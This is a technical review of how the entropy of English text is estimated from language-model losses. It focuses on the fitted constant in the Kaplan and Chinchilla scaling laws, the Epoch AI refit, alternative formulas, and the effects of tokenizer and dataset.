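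Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, estimated 0.57 to 0.62 bits per word for essays by 18 models, 0.72 for written American English and 1.26 for transcribed speech. These figures are far too low. At about 5.5 characters per word, 0.72 bits per word is 0.13 bits per character. Scharringhausen counted strings of up to six characters and used an exponential curve to extrapolate to unlimited context, but the samples were too small to cover the possible strings. Some fits gave negative entropies, which are impossible.

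The comparison between people and models has problems too. The models wrote essays on the same list of about 1,070 subjects, mostly countries, capitals, apples and animals, so their combined output is probably far more repetitive than a varied collection of human writing. The estimates also barely changed when Scharringhausen raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, which makes unlikely tokens more common and should have increased any good measure of entropy.

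*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) found almost no difference, with averages of 0.74 bits per character for 197 long texts by GPT-5 and 0.77 for 4,341 texts from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books. The standard deviations were 0.08 and 0.12, much larger than the gap between the averages. The method infers a simple model from the strings in each text, without any other training data. Both averages are probably too low, because Mahoney's and Teahan and Cleary's programs needed over 2 bits per character when they started untrained on a single book. Tanaka-Ishii found that measures of entropy based on repeated strings grew faster with string length in GPT-5's stories than in human novels, but did not estimate an entropy rate for either.

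Even an accurate entropy figure for model-written text would not estimate the entropy floor for human text. The entropy of a model's own output can be above or below that floor, unlike its loss on human text. Cao and colleagues found that base models drift towards higher entropy when they sample freely, while instruction training and low temperatures reduce entropy. A model that always picks its most likely token produces text with zero entropy given the prompt.

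## The constant terms in scaling laws, from Kaplan to Chinchilla

Any measured loss includes some error by the model. Researchers can use a scaling law to estimate that error and subtract it. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, fit a formula to the losses, and calculate the loss it predicts for an infinitely large model trained on infinite data. If such a model would make no errors, its predicted loss is the entropy of the text.

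Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.00 nats per token, a model ten times larger has 2.50, and one a hundred times larger has 2.25. The second tenfold increase removed half as much loss as the first. If the improvement keeps halving with each tenfold increase, all further increases together will remove another 0.25 nats, and the loss will level off at 2.00. This limit is the fitted constant, which papers write as E or L∞. In practice, researchers use many more models and choose the constant and rate of decline that best match all the losses.

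### Kaplan's power laws

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, left the constant out. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* they trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They fitted three laws, with losses in nats per token:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

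L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and token positions. D is the number of training tokens. C is the amount of computation used in training, in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each), when the developer divides it optimally between model size and training. Each law applies when its resource is the only one limiting the model.

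Under the first law, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, however large the model already is. The predicted loss falls to 1 nat per token at 88 trillion parameters and to half a nat at about 9,000 times that size, and it keeps falling towards zero. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trends must eventually level off because language has some entropy, but they saw no sign of this in their data.

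Kaplan et al. made a rough guess at the entropy from a contradiction between two of their scaling laws. In their most compute-efficient training runs, ten times as much compute called for only about 1.8 times as much data. Under the data law, the lowest loss possible with that much data falls slowly as compute grows. The compute law predicts a faster fall. With enough compute, it predicts a loss below the data law's limit, so at least one of the laws must fail by that point.

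The researchers put the crossing at about 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 1.7 nats per token. They conjectured that a model at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy. They called these values highly uncertain, because small changes in the exponents could move them by a factor of ten. The rounded coefficients printed above, for example, give a crossing at about 100,000 petaflop-days and 1.5 nats. The data coefficients from the paper's joint fit of size and data give a crossing at about 1.3 nats.

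The guess is imprecise, but there are stronger reasons to set it aside. Two straight lines with different slopes always cross, whether or not there is a floor nearby. A follow-up study by several of the same researchers found a similar crossing for models of small images, after subtracting a fitted constant from each law, but that crossing was above the estimated entropy and so could not mark it. DeepMind's Chinchilla study later found that data should grow roughly with the square root of compute, much faster than Kaplan's group had thought. At that rate Kaplan's data law falls as C^(−0.048), almost parallel to the compute law, and the contradiction that produced the guess nearly disappears.

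### Constants for images, video and mathematics

The follow-up study was by Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They trained transformers on several kinds of data and added a constant to the formula:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is either model size or compute. They took L∞ as an estimate of the data's entropy and the second term as an estimate of the model's KL divergence. This reading assumes that an infinitely large transformer trained on infinite data would match the true distribution exactly.

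The table gives some of their constants, in nats per token. For images, a token is the brightness of one colour in one pixel. For mathematics, it is one character of the answer.

| Data | Constant from model size | Constant from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 | 3.13 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 | 2.21 |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.28 | 0.14 |
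| Language | none | none |

The constants for the smallest images are the most convincing because they require little extrapolation. By the fitted formula, the loss of a model with a billion parameters is only about 0.02 nats per token above the constant, or about 4 nats for a whole image whose estimated entropy is 602 nats. Fitting the loss against the amount of training data gave a third estimate, 599 nats per image. The agreement shows that the extrapolation is stable, but it doesn't rule out a weakness that all transformers share, since Henighan and colleagues used transformers for every estimate.

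They also converted 64 × 64 images into short sequences of codes before training. The constant was 1,047 nats per image when each image was encoded as 256 codes, and 3,246 when the same images were encoded as 1,024. There is less to predict in the shorter encoding because it keeps less detail. So a fitted constant is at best the entropy of the data in the form the model receives.

Mathematics is a test case because its true entropy is known. Each question determines its answer, so a perfect predictor would have zero loss, but the fits gave constants of 0.28 and 0.14 nats. These figures come from problems harder than those in training, and the researchers expected some loss to remain on them however well the models learned the easier ones. Part of each constant is therefore a failure to generalise, which the formula doesn't separate from real uncertainty.

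For language, Henighan and colleagues used results from OpenAI's GPT-3 and smaller versions of it. The largest model had 175 billion parameters, far more than any of the image models, but the researchers wrote that they could not yet obtain a meaningful estimate of the entropy. The language results still followed a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, with no clear bend towards a floor. The largest models were also still improving when training stopped, which makes any bend harder to interpret.

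The constant in a scaling law is hard to estimate when the losses form a nearly straight line on a log-log plot. Suppose three models, each ten times larger than the last, have losses of 2.50, 2.00 and 1.60 nats. Each loss is 20% below the one before, so the fitted constant is zero. If the last loss were 0.02 nats higher, the constant would be 0.42 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their losses varied by about 0.02 nats from the random seed alone.

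Setting the constant to zero assumes that the irreducible loss is zero, and this changes the rest of the fit. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models, an open series trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the constant roughly halved the exponent and made the fit's mean squared error almost ten times as large. They expect the language exponent of 0.07 in the 2020 study is too low for the same reason.

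The image models could still have much to learn when their loss was close to the constant. When Henighan and colleagues retrained them to classify pictures, accuracy kept improving with model size well after the loss on predicting pixels had almost levelled off. Kaplan's group had described a similar idea with a thought experiment. Adding random tokens to every text would raise every model's loss by the same amount without making any model worse, so the loss above that noise would measure a model's quality better than the total loss. Forecasts based on the gap between the loss and the constant use the same reasoning, and they need a value for the constant.

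### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind added a constant term to the scaling law for language in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, books and news. They tried three methods of finding the best model size for a given amount of compute.

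In the first, they trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed compute at nine levels and varied the size of the model. Neither method requires any assumption about the floor. The third fits a single formula to the final losses from both experiments:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues derive the three terms by comparing three predictors. The first is the best possible predictor given as many previous tokens as the models can take in. Its loss is E, which they say should correspond to the entropy of natural text. The second is the best transformer with N parameters, and A/N^α is the extra loss from its limited size. The third is the transformer that training produces after one pass through D tokens, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data and from stopping optimisation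 early.

Any loss can be split this way, but the fit also assumes that one extra loss shrinks as a power law in N alone and the other as a power law in D alone. The fitted exponents were lower than the value of about a half that theory suggested for simpler cases.

To find the five unknown numbers, the researchers minimised the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. They used a penalty that limits the influence of runs far from the curve, and repeated the search from a grid of 4,500 starting points in case it settled on a poor solution. The result was

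L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

in nats per token. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructs the original data, and Barkeshli and colleagues get a constant of 1.82 when they refit the formula to it.

The team then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Putting these numbers into the published formula gives the following losses, in nats per token.

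| Part of the loss | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Limited model size, A/N^α | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Limited data, B/D^β | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.99 |

Gopher has a higher predicted loss than Chinchilla because its smaller dataset adds more loss than its larger size removes. If the constant is the entropy, 87% of Chinchilla's predicted loss is uncertainty that no model can remove. About a third of the remaining 0.25 nats comes from the model's limited size and two thirds from its limited data. An infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.85 nats.

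The constant is well below the losses it was fitted to. For 3 × 10²¹ operations, the largest budget in the second experiment, the formula's lowest loss is about 2.23 nats. The fit therefore extrapolates down by more than half a nat to reach the constant, and that distance is over twice Chinchilla's reducible loss.

Kaplan's laws fit this range about as well. A forum post, *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, gives both studies' predictions as functions of total compute. The table lists the losses from the post's two formulas.

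| Training operations | Kaplan, nats per token | Chinchilla, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.64 | 2.61 |
| 10²² | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.67 | 1.91 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.18 | 1.77 |
| 10³⁰ | 0.83 | 1.72 |

The studies used different training texts, so small differences between the columns mean little. Up to 10²² operations, the two predictions differ by at most 0.05 nats, but by 10³⁰ one is less than half the other. A close fit to the available losses was therefore not enough to show what value the curve approaches.

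Kaplan's guess of 1.7 nats is close to the constant of 1.69 but doesn't independently support it. The guess relied on slow growth in training data, which the Chinchilla study rejected, and Kaplan's coefficients could as easily have given 1.3 or 1.5.

### What the constant measures

Some theoretical papers define the constant as the entropy. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) calls E the irreducible entropy of the data distribution, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates the floor with the loss of the best possible predictor. This is fine as a definition, but it doesn't establish that the value from a particular fit, such as 1.69, is the entropy.

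One critic of AI forecasts that use the Chinchilla formula argues that its constant term, E, is only the loss that one architecture, trained in one way on one collection of text, would approach in the limit. According to this critic, a different architecture or training method would have a different constant, and none of these constants is guaranteed to equal the entropy of the text.

Matthew Barnett, who built one of these forecasts, accepts the description but thinks the conclusion goes too far. He argues that the entropy of a text can itself be defined as the limit of the lowest loss over a class of models, as the class grows to include every possible predictor. If large transformers can approximate any predictor, their loss should approach the entropy too. Barnett grants that real transformers would probably fall short of this, for reasons such as limited context.

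A simple program illustrates the disagreement. It predicts each token by counting what followed the previous token in its training data. Barkeshli and colleagues show that, for a source in which each token depends only on the one before, the program's loss follows E + B/D almost exactly, where E is the true entropy. On English, the loss would also level off, but at the entropy given only one token of context. In Shannon's tables, the equivalent figure for letters is 3.32 bits, compared with at most 1.3 for a reader who sees 100 letters. The loss curve alone would not show that a better predictor could reach a much lower loss.

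Transformers are far more flexible than this program, which favours Barnett's view. For that view to hold, though, the best predictor must be among the transformers of growing size, and training must find it. If training always missed some pattern, whatever the model size and amount of data, the resulting loss would never shrink, and the fit would include it in E. The constants for mathematics problems show that this can happen, at least when the test data differ from the training data.

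Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers with only two layers and 100 tokens of context on educational web pages, and fitted a constant of 2.80 nats per token with the Chinchilla formula. With 50 tokens of context and a different training setup, the lowest constant in their fits was 3.18. Both are far above DeepMind's 1.69. This supports the critic's point that the constant depends on the models, but not that it would differ between two large, flexible architectures. The short contexts probably explain much of the gap, and the text also differs from DeepMind's.

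Barkeshli and colleagues also object that text has no true generating process and so no intrinsic entropy. E could therefore be, at best, the lowest possible loss on DeepMind's mixture of text, averaged over every position up to the models' context limit.

The constant E, 1.69 nats, could be above or below the entropy rate. Limited context and imperfect training both push it up, and a better kind of model might reach a lower loss. But the extrapolated value could also be too low, since no model in the study came close to a loss of 1.69.

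*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the entropy floor as an assumption to vary. Its main analysis uses 0.593 bits per byte, which the researchers extrapolated from the losses of publicly released models given 512 bytes of context. They then repeat the analysis with 0.638 bits per byte, the loss of Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Base, which was the lowest of any of these models.

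## How the fitting method and the curve change the constant

The Chinchilla constant is 1.69 nats per token. Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI repeated the fit to DeepMind's experiments in 2024 for *Chinchilla Scaling* and found a better-fitting value of 1.82. In 2026, a different formula gave 1.46 for almost the same training runs, with a range from 0.42 to 1.88. The data barely changed, so most of these differences come from the fitting procedure and the choice of formula.

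### The Chinchilla refit

The Epoch AI team did not have DeepMind's table of losses, so they recovered the losses from a figure in the paper. Each training run is a dot in the figure, with its position giving the model size and compute and its colour giving the loss. The figure is a vector graphic, so its file lists the position and colour of every dot. The colour scale has only 256 shades, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01 nats. The team recovered 245 of DeepMind's more than 400 runs, set five aside, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to the other 240 using DeepMind's method.

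| Coefficient | DeepMind's fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α (model size) | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β (data) | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The constant and the data exponent both rose by about four standard errors. The coefficients for model size changed by less than one.

Part of the original misfit came from rounding. DeepMind's paper gives β as 0.28, but comments in the paper's source file give 0.2849. With 100 billion training tokens, the rounded value makes the data term about 13% too large. Restoring the missing digits closes 87% of the gap in log-likelihood between the original fit and the refit but leaves the constant at 1.69.

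The constant was too low because DeepMind's fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit. The program adjusts the coefficients in small steps and stops when further steps hardly improve the fit. DeepMind had set it to minimise the average error per run instead of the total, which made every improvement hundreds of times smaller and so caused the early stop. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this after the replication appeared.

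The same mistake made the original result look far too precise. DeepMind's researchers estimated their uncertainty by refitting the formula to many random resamples of their runs, but each refit stopped close to its starting point, so the results hardly varied. They reported an interval from 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Epoch AI's interval is about 50 times wider, and its team calculated that an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would take about 600,000 training runs.

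The refit also agrees better with DeepMind's two other methods, which don't use the formula. Both put the best ratio at about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. At Chinchilla's scale, the best ratio is about 70 under the original formula and about 20 under the refitted one. This supports the new exponents, but supports the new constant only indirectly. E is the same however a developer divides compute between model size and data, so it doesn't affect which division is best.

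The five runs the team excluded had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. Their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute, and the team could not explain why. Including them raises the constant to 1.89 (standard error 0.04) and β to 0.45, so two per cent of the runs can move the constant by more than twice its reported standard error. Excluding them is reasonable if something went wrong in training, but they may also show that the formula fails when data is very scarce.

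A blog post also titled *Chinchilla Scaling* criticised how the team had read the figure. Its author extracted the data from the original PDF and got the same compute values but model sizes that differed by about 10%. The model-size axis has no tick marks, so the team had worked out its scale from the positions of the labels. After the Epoch AI researchers replied, the blogger concluded that a line labelled 40 billion parameters was actually at 39.55 billion, which explained the discrepancy.

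The dispute hardly affects the constant, E. The blogger's own refit gave 1.80, within one standard error of 1.82. An error that multiplied every model size by the same factor would change A and B but not E.

Many people had already used the original coefficients. Epoch AI's summary of *Chinchilla Scaling* lists uses in studies of running costs, carbon emissions and the supply of training text, and in Epoch AI's own estimate of the compute needed to train models that could replace human researchers.

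### Why the constant and the exponents trade off

The original fit and the refit give different values for the limit but predict almost the same losses for models of the size DeepMind tested. The table shows both predictions in nats per token, calculated from the unrounded coefficients.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, original | Loss, refit | Reducible, original | Reducible, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
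| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.106 | 2.131 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0 | 0 |

For the model with a billion parameters, the two predictions differ by less than 0.001 nats. The predicted benefit of more data is also similar. In the original fit, the data term is 0.48 nats and doubling the data removes 18% of it, or 0.086 nats. In the refit, the term is 0.36 nats and doubling removes 22%, or 0.080 nats. Because a smaller term that shrinks faster produces nearly the same improvement, the two fits are hard to distinguish using the experiments.

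At Chinchilla's size, in the third row, the predicted losses are still only 0.05 nats apart. But the refit's reducible loss is 0.16 nats, almost a third less than the original's 0.23. Nearly all of the difference is in the data term, which drops from 0.14 to 0.08 nats.

The general reason for the trade-off is easiest to see when only one resource varies. For a curve L = E + A/N^α on logarithmic axes, the steepness at any point is

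steepness = α × (L − E) / L

Suppose the loss is 2.5 nats and the measured steepness is 0.05. If E is zero, α must be 0.05. If E is 1.25, half of the loss is reducible and α must be 0.10. If E is 1.875, a quarter is reducible and α must be 0.20. All three combinations match the loss and the steepness at that point. They differ in how quickly the curve flattens as models grow, but this effect is much smaller and noise can easily hide it.

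The formula also explains why leaving out the constant roughly halved the exponent that Barkeshli and colleagues fitted to the Pythia models. A drop of that size is expected when the constant makes up nearly half of the loss.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, tested how much the choice of constant matters. They compared two designs for models that take text and images, one with a separate image-processing network and one without. For each design, they had the best loss at six compute budgets spanning a factor of ten. They assumed that both designs had the same constant, and noted that their data could not establish its value. They fixed the constant at values from 5% to 145% of the best-fitting one and refitted the other coefficients each time.

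Lowering the constant for text almost to zero cut the exponent from 0.097 to 0.073. On tasks with images, the exponent for the design with the separate network fell from 0.30 to 0.14. The simpler design kept the higher exponent on image tasks at every setting of the constant, but the forecast of when it should catch up was sensitive to the constant. Changing the constant by 10% in either direction gave forecasts ranging from 4.8 × 10²¹ to 9.0 × 10²¹ operations.

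### Whether a fitted floor is a measured one

Ignatov (2026) argues in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* that a fitted floor mostly reflects the shape of the curve and does not measure a floor.

The argument starts from the steepness s of the curve on logarithmic axes and its curvature κ, the rate at which the steepness declines. If the curve really is a power law plus a constant, the two determine how much of the error is irreducible:

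floor / current error = κ / (s² + κ)

A straight line on these axes gives a floor of zero, and the more the curve flattens, the higher the floor. But a curve can also flatten while the error keeps falling towards zero, and fitting a power law plus a constant to such a curve will still give a positive floor.

Ignatov describes a family of curves for which s²/κ is a linear function of the logarithm of the error. The slope of this line gives the shape of the curve, and its intercept gives the floor. Ignatov's conclusion that shape and floor are a single degree of freedom is too strong, because precise measurements over a wide enough range could determine both. Ignatov is right about the practical problem, though. The standard formula has no separate coefficient for shape, so any flattening of the curve is fitted as a floor.

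To show the size of the effect, Ignatov simulated curves that have no floor and fitted the standard formula to them. Each curve had 11 points, spanned a roughly 160-fold range in the resource, and included about 2% noise. The fitted floor ranged from 1% to 98% of the lowest error, depending only on how strongly the simulated curve flattened. Across 117 published curves, the median fitted floor was 96% of the lowest observed error, a figure the simulation reproduces using curves with no floor.

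One result from real data supports the argument. Ignatov fitted the error of image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, against three resources: the number of parameters and two measures of running time. If the floor were a property of the photographs, all three fits should give the same value. The estimated floors were 0.112, 0.124 and 0.085, and no single value lies within all three 90% intervals. But Henighan's constants for small images were nearly the same whether he fitted them against model size or compute.

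There are two reasons to be careful about applying this to language models. First, none of the 117 curves is a language model's loss; they come from fields such as image recognition, materials science and medicine. Second, the formula with a floor predicted better than a plain power law. When Ignatov hid the most resource-intensive third of each curve, the formula with a floor was typically off by 0.07 in log error, compared with 0.21 for the power law, and it did better on about 73% of the curves. This is good evidence that real curves flatten, but weaker evidence that they have floors, because a plain power law is only one of many curves without a floor.

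A simple calculation suggests that the problem does extend to language models. Let C be the number of training operations, and consider the formula

L(C) = 3.68 / (log₁₀ C − 17.05)^0.34

This formula has no floor, so its predicted loss falls towards zero, though extremely slowly. The table compares its losses, in nats per token, with those of the refitted Chinchilla formula, assuming the best split of compute between model size and data.

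| Training operations | Refitted Chinchilla formula | Formula without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 1.90 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.86 | 1.68 |
| 10³⁰ | 1.83 | 1.54 |

From 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations, roughly the range of DeepMind's experiments, the curve that levels off at 1.82 stays within 0.01 nats of the one that never levels off. The Epoch AI team could read the losses only to about that precision. The losses of the best models at each budget are therefore not enough by themselves to establish that a floor exists. However, no theory supports the formula without a floor, and DeepMind's data also include many runs far from the best division of compute, which give extra information about each term.

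### Other formulas and the limits they imply

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the Chinchilla formula. They differ in what they imply for a model with unlimited parameters and data.

| Formula | Loss in the limit |
|---|---|
| Power law without a constant (Kaplan) | Zero |
| Power laws plus a constant (Chinchilla) | E |
| Saturating formula (Bryant and Liu) | E, if data grows fast enough relative to model size |
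| Broken power law | A constant, but the curve may bend again beyond the data |
| Farseer, with exponents that vary with model size | Zero or a positive value, depending on the fitted signs |
| Neural-network regression | None |

The saturating formula is the one that gave 1.46 for DeepMind's runs. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, designed it to correct the Chinchilla formula's behaviour at small scales. With almost no training data, the Chinchilla formula predicts a nearly infinite loss. A model that has learned nothing can do much better than that by giving every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, its loss is ln 32,000, or 10.37 nats. Bryant and Liu call this ceiling L₀ and write

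L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

T is the number of training tokens including repeats, and D is the number without repeats. The last term in h accounts for overfitting, which occurs when a large model has too little data. The loss approaches the ceiling as h grows. When h is small, h/(1 + h) is close to h, so the formula behaves much like Chinchilla's.

On all 245 recovered runs, this formula gives a constant of 1.46, compared with 1.89 for the Chinchilla formula on the same runs. DeepMind's models saw each token only once, so T and D are equal, and the overfitting term acts as a second power law in the amount of data. This term has an exponent of only 0.18 and accounts for 64% of h at the centre of the data. Because it shrinks so slowly, much of it remains even at the largest run, which lowers the constant. At Chinchilla's size, Bryant and Liu's coefficients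 leave about 0.43 nats of reducible loss, compared with 0.16 in the Epoch AI refit.

A formula can predict losses more accurately without making the constant more certain. When Bryant and Liu left out of the fit the tenth of DeepMind's runs that used the most compute, their formula predicted those losses with a typical error of 0.8%, compared with 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula. But the 95% range for its constant is still 0.42 to 1.88. The omitted runs are not much larger than the others, so predicting them well provides little evidence about the limit.

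Bryant and Liu also fitted their formula to other published sets of language-model runs:

| Experiments | Data points | Constant (nats per token) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Chinchilla runs | 245 | 1.46 | 0.42–1.88 |
| Models trained on repeated data | 232 | 2.11 | 1.90–2.29 |
| Small models trained on unusually large amounts of data | 35 | 2.06 | 1.04–2.13 |
| Models trained with a schedule like Kaplan's | 238 | 0.00 | 0.00–2.17 |

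The experiments used different texts and tokenizers, so their constants are not comparable, but the widths of the ranges are informative. The last set has nearly as many data points as the first, but its largest model has only 0.9 billion parameters, and a constant of zero fits its data as well as one above 2. The narrowest range comes from the models trained on repeated data, probably because those experiments varied the total number of training tokens separately from the number of unique tokens. Bryant and Liu describe the constant as the hardest coefficient to identify, because identifying it requires runs in which model size, data and training length are all large.

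A broken power law joins several power-law segments with smooth bends. Each bend adds three coefficients, so the formula can follow almost any measured curve. But a bend beyond the largest model wouldn't appear in the measurements, and if there is one, the fitted constant could be too high or too low.

Barkeshli and colleagues also object to the Chinchilla formula's use of a single data exponent. When they fitted a separate curve for each model size in DeepMind's data, the exponent mostly varied from 0.3 to 0.6. The separate curves reduced the mean squared error to about a sixth, but they have many more coefficients. A neural network trained to predict the loss from model size and data roughly halved the error on held-out runs. The researchers recommend the network for finding the best model size, but it does not help to estimate the entropy because it has no constant and no meaningful limit.

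### Which practices narrow the range

*(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, ICLR 2025) reviewed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most left out details needed to reproduce their fits. The Epoch AI team, for example, had to get Chinchilla's unrounded coefficients from hidden comments and its losses from the colours in a figure. Publishing the losses and the fitting code makes mistakes easier to find, but it does not bring the losses closer to the floor.

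Most of these researchers resampled the runs, which measures how much the constant would vary if someone repeated similar experiments and fitted the same formula, but does not test the formula itself. For the 245 runs, the Chinchilla formula gives 1.89 with a standard error of 0.04, while Bryant and Liu's gives 1.46, about ten standard errors lower. Adding more runs of the same sizes, assuming that two designs share a floor, or dropping runs that fit badly would shrink the standard error without showing which formula is right. Dropping the five outliers from the Chinchilla refit reduces its standard error but also moves the constant by 0.07.

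Accurate short-range forecasts don't establish that the curve has a floor either. Chen and colleagues fitted their text curves to budgets of up to 8 × 10¹⁹ operations and predicted the loss at five times that budget to within about 1%. In the comparison above, the curves with and without a floor differ by even less than that over a thousandfold range.

Fitting several formulas gives a range that better reflects the uncertainty in the constant, though it is usually wider. Data can narrow the range where the formulas make different predictions. Repeating runs with different random seeds helps to measure the curvature, and varying model size, data and repetition separately helps to distinguish the terms. Larger runs help most. At 10²⁴ operations, the two curves in the comparison differ by 0.06 nats, three times the variation between random seeds that Kaplan's group estimated. A few careful runs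 at that scale could distinguish the curves if they used the same text, tokenizer and training method as the smaller runs.

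## How the dataset, tokenizer and context change the constant

Even a perfect fit would not give one constant for all English text. DeepMind's 1.69 nats per token applies to its own text mixture, tokenizer and limited context length. Changing any of these changes the constant, so a new tokenizer changes it even for the same text.

### From nats per token to bits per character

DeepMind's constant of 1.69 nats per token equals 2.44 bits per token. Its value in bits per character depends on the average token length. The table converts three of the constants researchers fitted to DeepMind's runs.

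| Constant (nats per token) | Bits per character at 3 characters per token | At 4 | At 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.46 (Bryant and Liu) | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 1.69 (DeepMind) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 1.82 (Epoch AI refit) | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

DeepMind's constant is within Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits if tokens average three or four characters, and below it if they average 4.8. A value below 0.6 would not contradict Shannon, because the player in his guessing game saw only 100 letters and his lower bound holds only for an ideal guesser. Changing the assumed token length from 3 to 4.8 characters lowers DeepMind's constant by 0.30 bits per character, which is more than the 0.13 separating the three disputed fits at four characters per token.

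Constants in nats per token are not comparable across tokenizers, even for the same text. Suppose 1,000 characters have an entropy of 600 bits. A tokenizer that splits them into 250 tokens has a floor of 2.4 bits per token, or 1.66 nats per token. One that splits them into 333 tokens has a floor of 1.25 nats per token.

An online forum discussion of Chinchilla shows how easily people confuse these units. One participant was surprised that the loss could never fall below 1.69, because they had seen estimates of about 0.7 for ideal prediction. The 0.7 was in bits per character and the 1.69 in nats per token. The person who pointed this out then multiplied 0.7 by three characters per token to get 2.1 bits, and compared that with Chinchilla's loss of just under 2 nats without converting bits to nats, which would have given 1.46.

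A different participant later counted tokens on a sample of web pages and found 4.36 characters per token for GPT-2's tokenizer and 4.18 for Google's T5 tokenizer, which uses the same software as DeepMind's. At 4.18 characters per token, DeepMind's constant is 0.58 bits per character, which is lower than 0.7, although it had looked more than twice as high.

In another thread, someone calculated 0.595 bits per character and noted how well it matched Shannon's estimate. They divided 2.43 bits per token by 4.09, which they got by multiplying a 51% compression ratio by 8 bits. The divisor should have been the average number of characters per token, and the result was reasonable only because that average happens to be close to 4.09.

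### Constants for web pages, mathematics and code

For *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues trained 88 models on each of six datasets, all with the same tokenizer and a context of 512 tokens. They fitted each dataset's losses with both the Chinchilla formula and a variant that combines the effects of model size and data differently.

| Collection | Main contents | Constant, variant formula | Constant, Chinchilla formula |
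|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Web pages | 2.17 | 2.15 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational web pages | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| SlimPajama | Web pages, books, code and other text | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| SmolLM Corpus | Educational web pages, machine-written textbooks and code | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| ProofPile 2 | Mathematical writing and code | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| StarCoder | Code | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Changing the formula moves each constant by at most 0.04 nats per token, while changing the text moves it by 1.3. The small effect of the formula is only weak evidence that the exact values are right, because both formulas assume a power law plus a constant.

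The differences between collections are more reliable than the values themselves. For models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the reducible losses on two collections are related by

loss₁ − E₁ = K × (loss₀ − E₀)^κ

with κ between 0.88 and 1.13. For FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, both K and κ are almost exactly 1, so the two losses differ by about 0.20 nats at every scale tested. That gap is visible in the measured losses and does not depend on a long extrapolation.

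Even with a shared tokenizer, the constants aren't fully comparable across datasets, because the tokenizer can produce shorter tokens on code than on prose. If tokens averaged three characters on StarCoder and four on FineWeb, the constants would be 0.41 and 0.78 bits per character. The floor for web text would then be 1.9 times as high as that of code, compared with 2.6 times per token.

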